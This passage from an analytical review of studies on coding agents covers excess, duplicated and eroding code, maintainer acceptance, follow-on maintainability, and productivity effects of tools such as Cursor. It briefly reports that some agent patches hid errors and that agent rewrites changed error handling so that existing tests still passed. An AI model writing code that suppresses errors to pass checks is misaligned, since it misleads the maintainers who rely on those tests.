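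At first, the small model learned to shorten patches only by imitating short versions. It cut too much, and the four systems solved 276 tasks on average. Further training on pairs of better and worse patches raised the average to 332. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that models trained by imitation to make small repairs coped badly with unfamiliar faults.

### What maintainers would merge

The study that Goel and colleagues cite was run by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 agent-written pull requests. Without knowing who had written each one, the maintainers decided whether to merge it or ask for changes. They would have declined roughly half of the agent patches that had passed the tests.

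The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The figure of roughly half already includes this adjustment.

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. The last category included verbose code, bad style and failure to follow the project's standards, and METR doesn't report how many patches the maintainers rejected for verbosity.

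The share of rejections for poor quality wouldn't be an upper limit either, because the category for breaking other code was meant for patches that touched unrelated parts of the program, and some of those changes were presumably unnecessary.

The review left out some kinds of excess. METR removed stray debugging files before the maintainers saw the patches, and told the maintainers to ignore the project's requirements for tests. Maintainers who had to read all the tests and documentation in an ordinary pull request might have been more annoyed by them or glad to have them.

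GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, possibly in part because it changes more code than a task needs. Zhu and colleagues had found that it made unusually large edits when repairing planted faults. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study and is now more than a year old, so the rejection rate for current models could be quite different.

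The agents also had only one attempt at each issue. A human contributor whose patch is too long usually gets a comment asking for a shorter one, and many of the rejected patches might have been acceptable after one such revision. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems too.

These changes were small, with the developers' patches averaging about 17 changed lines. In an earlier study, METR (2025) used much harder tasks, for which the developers had changed more than 500 lines on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. A task of that size gives an agent more opportunity to add things nobody needs, but also many more ways to leave something out.

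## Experiments in which code is extended again and again

Most of the experiments so far stop once an agent has delivered its code. In practice, somebody soon wants another feature, and the agent has to add it to whatever it wrote last time. Excess from each round could accumulate and make every new change harder. Researchers have fairly good evidence that excess accumulates, but much weaker evidence that it makes changes harder.

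### Programs built in steps

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs in stages, with three to eight steps per program and 196 steps in total. One program is a command-line tool for searching code. In the first step, the agent builds a version that finds exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that first assumes every file is Python will have to reorganise its program at the second step or work around the assumption with special cases.

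The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later step it receives the new requirements and its own code, but not its earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should accept and produce, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests. A step counts as solved only if the program passes the tests for that step and all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later step fail.

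None of the 15 models completed a whole program. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the steps, although it passed the basic tests for about two thirds of them. Most of the code that Orlanski and colleagues measured therefore had some fault.

### Verbosity and erosion

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or copied. A checker looks for 137 patterns of needlessly long code, such as a list rebuilt item by item where a built-in function would do, and for blocks that duplicate the structure of other blocks. Suppose the log script has grown to 200 lines. The patterns match 45 lines, 25 lines are copies, and 10 lines are in both groups. Each line counts only once, which leaves 60:

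$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{60}{200} = 0.30$$

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most tangled functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity with its length:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the log script has one function that does most of the work, with a complexity of 14 and 100 lines. A second has a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and a third has a complexity of 2 and 16 lines. Their masses are $14 \times 10 = 140$, $4 \times 5 = 20$ and $2 \times 4 = 8$. Only the first function is above the limit, so

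$$\text{erosion} = \frac{140}{140 + 20 + 8} \approx 0.83$$

If the agent splits the large function into two, each with a complexity of 7 and 50 lines, the erosion drops to zero, but the program stays the same length and does the same things. High erosion therefore suggests poor organisation, which often makes code hard to change, but it doesn't measure excess. Verbosity comes closer to measuring it, because someone could remove many of the copied lines without losing anything.

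Neither measure depends on whether anybody needs a feature. A tidy login page for the website owner's log totals, for example, would not raise either score, even if nobody needed it. The benchmark's requirements specify every step, so the experiment tests whether agents write too much code for requested features but can't show whether they add whole features of their own.

### How the programs changed

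Erosion rose between the first and last steps in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average program had 3.6 functions with a complexity of at least 10 at the first step and 23.7 at the last. Some of that increase is natural for a program that keeps gaining features. But verbosity and erosion are shares of the whole program, so they wouldn't rise if the new code were as tidy as the old.

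Most of the rise in verbosity came from copying. The share of duplicated code grew by 96%, while the wasteful patterns stayed about as common. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, describes one case, a program by Claude Opus 4.5 that simulates digital circuits. At the third step, the model wrote a 65-line function to read values such as binary numbers. The fourth step required a third kind of value, "unknown", so the model copied the function and adapted it. Adding an option to the original function would have saved more than 60 lines. The model added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining steps but never merged the two functions.

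Agents also kept adding to functions that were already too big. In another program, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python tool to read the user's options. By the eighth step it had replaced that tool with its own code, which handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. The function had grown to 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92.

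Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to well-known libraries. The projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' programs. Only 18 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. One of them was Transformers, a popular machine-learning library that keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

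The projects' own histories also showed less decline. Erosion rose in 53% of them, well below the agents' 77%. But verbosity rose in 68%, not far below the agents' 75.5%, so human projects also tend to become more verbose over time. The difference is mainly that agents' code does so faster, with verbosity rising by 0.0144 per step, compared with 0.0022 between sampled versions of a typical human project.

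That comparison of speed isn't very fair, because the agents' programs were new and fairly small, while many of the human projects were large and mature. Adding 50 copied lines to a clean 500-line program raises its verbosity from zero to 0.09, but adding them to a clean 100,000-line library raises it by only 0.0005. Nobody asked human programmers to build the 36 programs under the same conditions, so we don't know how much their code would have declined.

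### Asking for better code, and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues also tried instructions that told agents to avoid needless checks, trivial helper functions and single functions that do everything. Across all steps, these instructions lowered erosion by 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for GPT-5.5. They lowered verbosity by 28% to 36%. (The paper's abstract says the improvement was at most a third, but its detailed results show a larger one for erosion.)

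The programs started out better but mostly still got worse. The researchers put the average decline at 1.3 percentage points per step, about the same as without the instructions. Only GPT-5.4's programs were better at the end than at the start. The instructions may also have made the programs less reliable, since the share of steps that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 14.8% (29 steps) to 9.2% (18 steps). The share didn't change for GPT-5.3-Codex.

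Newer models write less verbose code. Several appear on *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. The table compares some of them with two earlier models and the human projects.

| Code written by | Reasoning setting | Verbosity | Erosion | Steps solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 0.48 | 0.76 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
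| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.35 | 0.70 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 0.24 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 0.24 | 0.47 | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 0.23 | 0.70 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 0.16 | 0.56 | 16.3% |
| Human projects | | 0.19 | 0.34 | |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra was less verbose than the average human project, but its erosion was well above the human average and slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. Extra reasoning helped both Astra and Opus 5.5 write tidier code, but each step cost roughly three to four times as much. The leaderboard gives only averages over all steps, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' programs still get worse as they grow.

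The decline may be avoidable even without a better model. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents a report after every turn in which they had changed code. The report listed each changed function with a complexity above 6, and the researchers asked the agent to bring it under that limit. A comparison group received the same general advice about writing maintainable code, equally often, but no measurements. In three of the four models tested, erosion on SlopCodeBench averaged between 0.43 and 0.70 with the advice alone, but stayed below about 0.02 at every step with the complexity reports.

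However, much of this improvement came from splitting functions, which is the easiest way to lower erosion. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for those three models. The programs still became somewhat simpler, with 14% to 21% fewer branches in total. Code from the fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had little erosion left to remove, because the general advice had already cut it by 0.38.

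### Rewriting what already exists

Agents also duplicate code when they extend projects that people wrote. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents added features to established Python libraries in 75 chains of five tasks. An AI model wrote the tasks and a reference solution for each. Every reference solution called functions that were already in the library or that earlier tasks had required. The researchers checked whether the agents called the same functions or wrote the logic again.

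A function counted as rewritten if the agent didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it relies on. After the first task, 13.8% of the chains contained such a rewrite. By the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests the agents passed barely changed.

The steep rise doesn't mean that agents rewrote things more often as they went on. A chain stays in the count once it contains a single rewrite. If 13.8% of chains gained a rewrite at every task, independently of what had happened before, the share after five tasks would be

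$$1 - (1 - 0.138)^5 \approx 0.52$$

which is very close to what Ma and colleagues found. A steady habit is enough to leave duplicate logic in half of the projects after only five tasks.

Other results do suggest that reuse gets worse. At first, agents called 83.9% of the relevant functions from their own earlier work, but by the last task they called only 69.1%. They opened the code of nearly all of these functions, so they hadn't overlooked the ones they didn't call. Developers have complained about agents failing to reuse code, and this experiment suggests that the problem is common.

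### Does the next change become harder?

Duplicate or tangled code may not stop an agent from adding the next feature, even if it is unpleasant to look at. In Orlanski and colleagues' own data, a program's pass rate at the next step had almost no correlation with its erosion (−0.02) or its duplicated code (−0.04).

Length had a stronger relationship with results at the next step. Longer programs tended to pass fewer tests (a correlation of −0.21) and to cost more to extend (0.50). But programs are longest near the end of a task, when the requirements may also be hardest, so length itself may not be the cause. An agent also has more to read in a longer program, even if every line is necessary.

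A fairer test would give the same agent the same task on two versions of the code, one written by a person and one by an agent. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CodeThread. For each benchmark task, based on a real project, the researchers deleted the bodies of the functions the task concerned and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and didn't already solve the task. The agent then attempted the original task once on its own version and once on the developers'.

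Four models each attempted tasks from four benchmarks, giving 16 comparisons. Agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code in 12 of them, more in three and the same number in one. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro (13.1 points before rounding). Across the models, the average drop was 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for restructuring existing code.

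Some of the comparisons are too small to mean much. One benchmark contributed only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there represents two tasks. Each agent also attempted each task only once with each version, and agents' results vary between attempts. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded with one version and failed with the other. The developers' version was the successful one in 64% of them. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been roughly even, so the disadvantage of agent-written code is probably real, although that code was the better starting point in the other 36%.

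Patel and colleagues then checked whether differences in cyclomatic complexity, nesting, number of statements or variety of symbols could explain which of the two versions succeeded. None of these helped to predict the outcome, but the estimates were imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of size or complexity.

When the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, the odds that only the developers' version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Suppose the log script has a function that reads dates and raises an error if a date is malformed. An agent writes its own version, which returns an empty value instead. The existing tests still pass because they use only valid dates. The next task is to count the malformed entries. Code that counts the errors would work with the original function, but with the agent's version it would always report zero.

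This is unrequested behaviour, like much of the surplus code that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches. A single extra check can cause such a problem while barely lengthening the program. But unrequested behaviour explains only some of the failures. Among the failures on agent-written code where the agent had changed how input or errors were handled, an AI model traced about a fifth to that change. The researchers didn't find the cause of about three quarters of them.

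### When the inherited code is already broken

Patel and colleagues excluded any first version that failed the existing tests. In ordinary use, an agent may have to continue from code that doesn't work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from their own, with the same task and hidden tests.

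Five coding systems each ran with two models. All ten combinations solved fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code, with an average loss of 5.6 percentage points over 1,996 pairs. On the first task in each sequence, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the later loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

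About two thirds of the time, the agent's own code was already failing tests from earlier tasks, so the researchers separated these cases from those in which the inherited code worked. Each difference in the table is the result on the agent's code minus the result on the developers' code.

| Agent's inherited code | Paired tasks | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
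| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

The last column makes broken code look especially bad because the agent has to repair old faults that nobody told it about. The column for the new task alone better shows whether the next change became harder. A loss of 7.6 points on 1,349 tasks is about 103 tasks, and a loss of 1.4 points on 647 is about 9, so more than nine tenths of the lost tasks came from cases where the agent inherited broken code.

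One agent had to add a function that reads a description of code changes from text. It split the text into lines and lost the line-ending characters, so the hidden tests failed. Next, it had to let another part of the program accept text too. The agent found its earlier code, copied the same approach and failed again. When it started the second task from the developer's version of the code instead, it copied the developer's approach and succeeded.

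When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage was too small to measure. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that an earlier change had happened to solve and some that they couldn't check, which left 619 pairs. On these, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code if the earlier tests also had to pass, and the researchers conclude that they can rule out a loss of more than half a point. That conclusion is a little strong, because on the new task alone agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, and the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 3.8 points.

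Pan and colleagues also came closest to testing the effect of excess code itself. For the same 619 pairs, they compared how many lines the agent and the developers had changed in the earlier tasks. Agents that had changed more lines than the developers were not noticeably more likely to fail the next task or to use more tokens. But only 36 tasks succeeded on the developers' code and failed on the agent's, too few to rule out that a substantially longer patch halves the odds of such a failure or more than doubles them.

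Small patches also caused trouble. One agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks some of the names that Python 2 used. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later the project gained code that used the old names elsewhere in the file, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The developer's broader fix was easier to build on, though it might have looked like over-editing at first.

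The two studies seem to disagree about code that passes its tests, since Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage and Pan and colleagues found almost none. Patel and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also made agents rewrite the functions that the next task concerned, so any small difference in behaviour was likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, about 40% of the later tasks didn't touch any file that the developers had changed earlier in the sequence. Many of the failures in CodeThread may also have come from broken behaviour that the existing tests had missed, in which case both studies point to the same problem.

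### Changing only the tidiness of the code

Researchers at SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, made tidier and messier versions of the same software to isolate the effect of untidiness. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), AI agents either degraded a clean project or cleaned up a messy one, and tests checked that its behaviour stayed the same. Comparing agents' code with developers' code can't isolate this effect, because the two versions may also behave differently. The messier versions broke more of SonarSource's rules and had more complicated code, but they weren't always longer.

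The researchers made six such pairs and wrote 33 tasks for them, mostly in the parts where the two versions differed most. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version. It did equally well on both, but on the tidier code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, a modest reduction, and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. The finding of equal success is more believable because a seller of code-checking tools would presumably have liked to find a difference there too.

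In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, complexity reports made agents' programs much less eroded while the agents were still working on them. When agents received these reports along with similar ones about untested lines, the share of hidden tests they passed on SlopCodeBench fell by 1.7 points on average (margin of error −3.6 to +0.1). The tidier structure therefore didn't help agents pass more tests and may have led them to pass slightly fewer. The researchers found no clear gain or loss on two other benchmarks.

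They still expect simpler code to pay off in larger programs. They point out that the programs in SlopCodeBench are far smaller than the codebases of millions of lines that agents may eventually maintain. They also note that many failures come from misread requirements, which tidier code can't prevent. Both points are reasonable. Half of the projects in SWE-Maintain had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and each sequence had only three tasks. Excess code that builds up over years could do harm that these experiments are too short to detect. But that is a prediction, and so far the experiments show much more clearly that broken behaviour hinders agents than that bloat does.

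Agents also made all the follow-on changes in these experiments. Patel and colleagues considered testing people but would have had to recruit many developers. Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later work by keeping the tests passing, rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. That may be good advice for a project that only agents will ever maintain, but for other projects it goes beyond the evidence, because people who maintain code have to spend time understanding it, and none of these experiments measured that time.

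## Open-source projects before and after adopting AI tools

The experiments on extending code each lasted only a few tasks. Public projects on GitHub keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can follow real software for months. But teams decide for themselves when to use an agent and for what, and nobody records which lines of code the work needed.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Teams can keep instructions for Cursor in a configuration file in the project, and the date of the first such file shows roughly when they adopted it. The researchers found these files in 3,306 projects and kept the 806 with at least 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), to exclude toy projects. Most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They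 were generally small, and half had three contributors or fewer.

For comparison, the researchers matched each project that adopted Cursor with three that never did but used the same programming language and were about as likely to adopt it. They estimated that likelihood from each project's age and its monthly activity over the latest six months. Many adopters shared a match, so the comparison group had 1,380 projects.

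For each month from January 2024 to August 2025, He and colleagues counted the commits and the lines added, without separating tests from other code. They also ran SonarQube, an automatic checker, to measure the number of warnings about possible problems, the share of duplicated lines, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The warnings and the complexity are totals for the whole project, so they normally rise as it grows.

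Difference-in-differences compares the change in the adopters with the change in the other projects. Suppose a project's complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,540 after it adopts Cursor, while that of similar projects rises from 1,000 to 1,100 over the same months. The others grew by 10% without Cursor, so the estimated effect is smaller than 54%:

$$\frac{1{,}540 / 1{,}000}{1{,}100 / 1{,}000} = 1.40$$

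That is a rise of 40%. (On a logarithmic scale, this ratio becomes a difference between two differences, hence the name.) In practice, He and colleagues used the projects and months without Cursor to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without it. This works only if adopters and non-adopters would have developed alike without Cursor, which is more plausible because they did so in the months before adoption.

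| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | yes |
| Warnings | +30.3% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |
| Complexity | +41.6% | yes |

The gain in added lines was confined to the first two months. In the first, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, and made 55% more commits. The warnings and complexity stayed up after the burst had ended. (A passage in the paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at about 25%, but the results give 41.6%.)

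The researchers also tested whether warnings and complexity had risen more than the amount of code would predict. When they held constant the size of the project, the lines added that month and the previous month's score, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. The 9% isn't simply the part of the 41.6% that code growth leaves unexplained, because this analysis also adjusts for the previous month's complexity, and monthly increases could build on one another.

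Teams' reasons for adopting Cursor are harder to rule out as an explanation, because a team might start using it when it is about to build something big. Matching projects on their past six months can't detect such a plan, and a big new feature would bring a burst of added lines and a lasting rise in complexity even if people wrote it by hand. The rises in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where people who had edited Cursor's files made at least 80% of the commits. This is consistent with Cursor causing the rises, but also with a few developers having adopted it to start something new.

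Projects in both groups may also have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with the ordinary mix of tools in 2024 and 2025, not with code written entirely by hand. He and colleagues analyzed the 382 adopters with signs of other tools separately from the rest. The main results held in both subsets and were stronger in the projects that seemed to use only Cursor.

### Whether complexity slowed the projects down

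He and colleagues also tested whether high complexity in one month led to fewer added lines in the next. A simple correlation could mislead because something else, such as a large rewrite, might change both. So they used only the part of each month's complexity that they could predict from values two and three months earlier, which a later rewrite can't have affected.

Higher complexity did precede lower output. The estimated coefficient was −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the complexity multiplies the next month's added lines by

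$$2^{-0.718} \approx 0.61$$

which is a drop of 39%. The paper gives the drop as 64.5%, but that appears to be a slip, since $2^{0.718}$ is 1.645 and the minus sign has gone missing. The same correction reduces the effect of doubling the warnings from 50.3% to about 33%.

Complexity rose by 41.6% in the typical adopter, which would reduce the added lines by about 22%, far too little to explain why the initial burst disappeared. By the study's estimates, complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor, and He and colleagues think that unlikely. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Output remained higher in months when someone was still editing Cursor's configuration files.

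Added lines are also an awkward measure of speed when the worry is excess code. A team would look slow if it spent a month merging duplicate functions and fast if it built an unneeded login page.

### More copying and less moving

GitClear, which sells code analytics, has tracked changes in code over several years. Its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* offers to produce the same data for readers' own teams, so the company benefits when managers worry about things it can measure.

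Its latest analysis, made with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. About a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these trends:

| What GitClear measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Repeated blocks of at least five meaningful lines | +81% |
| Code that suppresses errors or unexpected input | +47% |
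| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Existing code that developers moved, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse | −70% |
| Changes to code untouched for more than a year | −74% |

The rise in error suppression is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that some of the removable code in agents' patches hid errors. According to LeadDev, GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, sees signs that duplication is now growing more slowly. The data begin in 2023, when many developers were already using AI to complete lines of code, although LeadDev describes the figures as comparisons with the time before AI.

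Figures for moved code can also mislead when they are shares of all changes. GitClear reports in a research summary that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025. Suppose a team changes 100 lines a week, 25 of them by moving existing code, and then starts using an agent that adds 150 lines of new tests a week. The team still moves 25 lines, but they are now only 10% of the 250 changed lines, so the share can fall about this far even if the team reorganises as much code as before. By contrast, the share of copied code rose from 8% to 18%. If the total amount of changed code also grew, the amount of copied code must have grown even faster.

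He and colleagues found no clear rise in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. Their checker usually counts a repeated block only if it has at least ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would miss many of the short copies that GitClear counts. They also compared adopters with similar projects over the same months, whereas GitClear compared one year with another. A trend over years can't isolate the effect of AI, because GitClear's mix of customers may have changed, or companies may have started more new projects and neglected old ones for reasons unrelated to AI. But agents also failed to reuse code in controlled experiments, so AI probably accounts for some of the increase GitClear found.

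GitClear also compared developers directly, and reported in January 2026 that heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much durable code (code that nobody deletes or rewrites within weeks) as people who didn't use AI, and nine times as much churn. Churn may therefore have grown only about as fast as output. GitClear says part of the difference arose because the heaviest AI users tended to be top performers already.

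### What happens to agents' code after the merge

Churn is the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. GitClear (2024) projected that churn would be twice as high in 2024 as in 2021. If agents' code is responsible for such a rise, developers should revert or update it sooner than human code in the same projects.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that code written by AI agents was changed or deleted less often than code written by people. They followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects, leaving out third-party and automatically generated code. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones.

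In the first two weeks, the figures were 9.6% for people, 12.0% for Devin (an agent sold as an autonomous engineer), and 8.3% for the other agents, mostly GitHub Copilot and Codex. These percentages give every pull request equal weight. When Rahman and colleagues gave every line equal weight instead, a few huge pull requests dominated, and the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically clear.

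Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference in how soon agents' and humans' code changed overall, but agents' lines received bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. The difference is small, at 13 lines per thousand, but could still mean a lot of work if each bug took hours to find. People made more than half of the bug-fix changes to agents' code.

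Agents' code also needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed pull requests was associated with a maintenance burden about 6% higher. But the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined accounted for only 6% of the variation between projects in total, so review can't be the main reason agents' code lasted better in some projects than in others.

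Conclusions about how long code lasts before it is changed depend partly on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed their data in 88 ways. Almost none of the analyses suggested that code from Copilot and similar agents changed sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses suggested this when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

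Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They again found no clear overall difference, but whether agents' code received more fixes depended on how they identified fixes. They cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which agents' pull requests were more likely than human ones to need a follow-up fix within 30 days. Agents' code may well need more repairs, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

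It is also uncertain who wrote some of the code. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests labelled as agents' work and found that people had substantially changed 22% alongside the agent and had written another 6% themselves. Code labelled as human can also contain undisclosed AI suggestions. Both kinds of mislabelling would tend to hide a real difference.

The studies also cover old models. *Will It Survive?* only includes pull requests from August 2025 or earlier, and even Xia and Miller's data stop in May 2026. Finding out whether code lasts a year takes a year, and by then developers have usually moved on to newer models.

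How long code survives is a poor measure of whether it was needed. If the website owner's application had a login page that nobody used, nobody would have much reason to edit it, and it could stay unchanged for years. A useful function in a busy part of a program might change every week. These studies are evidence against the idea that people quickly throw away what agents write, but unneeded code is arguably worse if it stays than if it is deleted.

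In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for particular problems instead. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits labelled as AI-written, in 6,299 projects, ignoring tests. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, and 89% of these were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

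Unused variables, function arguments and imported components, which are plainly excess code, made up at least one in seven of all the problems. They are easy to delete, and AI can help do it. The AI-written commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, so they left the projects very slightly tidier by this measure. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

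In the projects' latest versions, 22.7% of the problems that AI had introduced remained. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, which suggests that developers mostly remove such problems early or not at all. Liu and colleagues didn't examine human commits, so their figures can't show whether people introduce fewer problems than AI does or fix more of the ones they introduce.

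## How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Code can stay in a project for years without reaching users. Two large studies measured how much code written with AI tools becomes finished software, one among individual developers on GitHub and the other among companies. Both found that the amount of code grew much faster than the amount of finished software.

### From lines of code to releases

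Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. An interactive agent, such as Claude Code, carries out a task while the developer watches and approves its changes. An autonomous agent, such as the one GitHub sells, works on a task alone and then submits a pull request. The autocomplete users started using it in 2022, and the agent users started in 2025.

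Developers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, as teams may have done with Cursor. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had recently been about as active, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Going back a year also made it less likely that the matched developers were using AI unnoticed. The table shows how much more activity had risen among adopters than among their matches 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

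| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests opened | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |

The 741% rise is for agents that work alongside a developer. Autonomous agents added slightly fewer lines but more pull requests, and there is no figure for their releases because they can't publish software themselves. Demirer and colleagues also add the three rows together, which gives 17.3 times as many lines and 1.3 times as many releases for someone who adopts all three tools. These totals combine effects on different groups of developers, three years apart.

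To check that they weren't just measuring bursts of activity, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI: a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software into containers. Commits also jumped after people adopted these, but the increase soon faded to 14% for the subscription and 23% for Docker. So bursts of activity can't explain most of the 109% rise in commits with interactive agents.

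The 741% is an average of each developer's percentage change. Like the averaged ratios of patch length, it gives a lot of weight to people who started with very few lines, so it is a poor measure of the change in total output.

The figures for releases cover only the one in eight or so agent users who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because the researchers couldn't calculate a percentage change for the others. Those developers were probably more active than most, and interactive agents made less difference to active developers. Commits rose by 62% in the most active quarter of developers and by 217% in the least active. So part of the drop from 741% to 20% probably comes from comparing different people. The change in releases also varied by tool, with a 29% rise among Claude Code's users but no noticeable rise among users of Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

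Demirer and colleagues collected developers' activity only from projects' main branches, so most of the remaining code had already been added to the project, not stopped by reviewers. Some of it had presumably passed a review, and some had gone straight in because the developer worked alone.

A count of releases also ignores how much each one contains. Someone who publishes a new version every month may keep doing so with an agent's help, but put five new features in each version instead of one. Users would get far more software, but the number of releases wouldn't change. Some of the code may also come out later. Quartz (2026) points out that code can ship weeks or months after it is written, and releases did rise gradually.

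Wordy code could explain another part of the gap. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that agents are known for writing it, and that it would raise the number of lines without adding substance. But wordiness can't explain why commits rose about five times as much as releases in percentage terms, because longer code doesn't create extra commits. The average commit didn't get smaller either, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more commits.

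### A ceiling on what extra code can add

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of production in six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Developers build each later stage from units of the one before, which takes further effort, such as testing, reviewing or deciding what belongs together. In this model, a developer can get code with little effort but still has to do all the later work.

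How much the later work limits the output of finished software depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, a bus company with ten drivers can't run more than ten buses at once, even if it buys another bus. If it is well above one, plenty of code can largely replace the later work. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so software is much closer to the fixed-proportions case.

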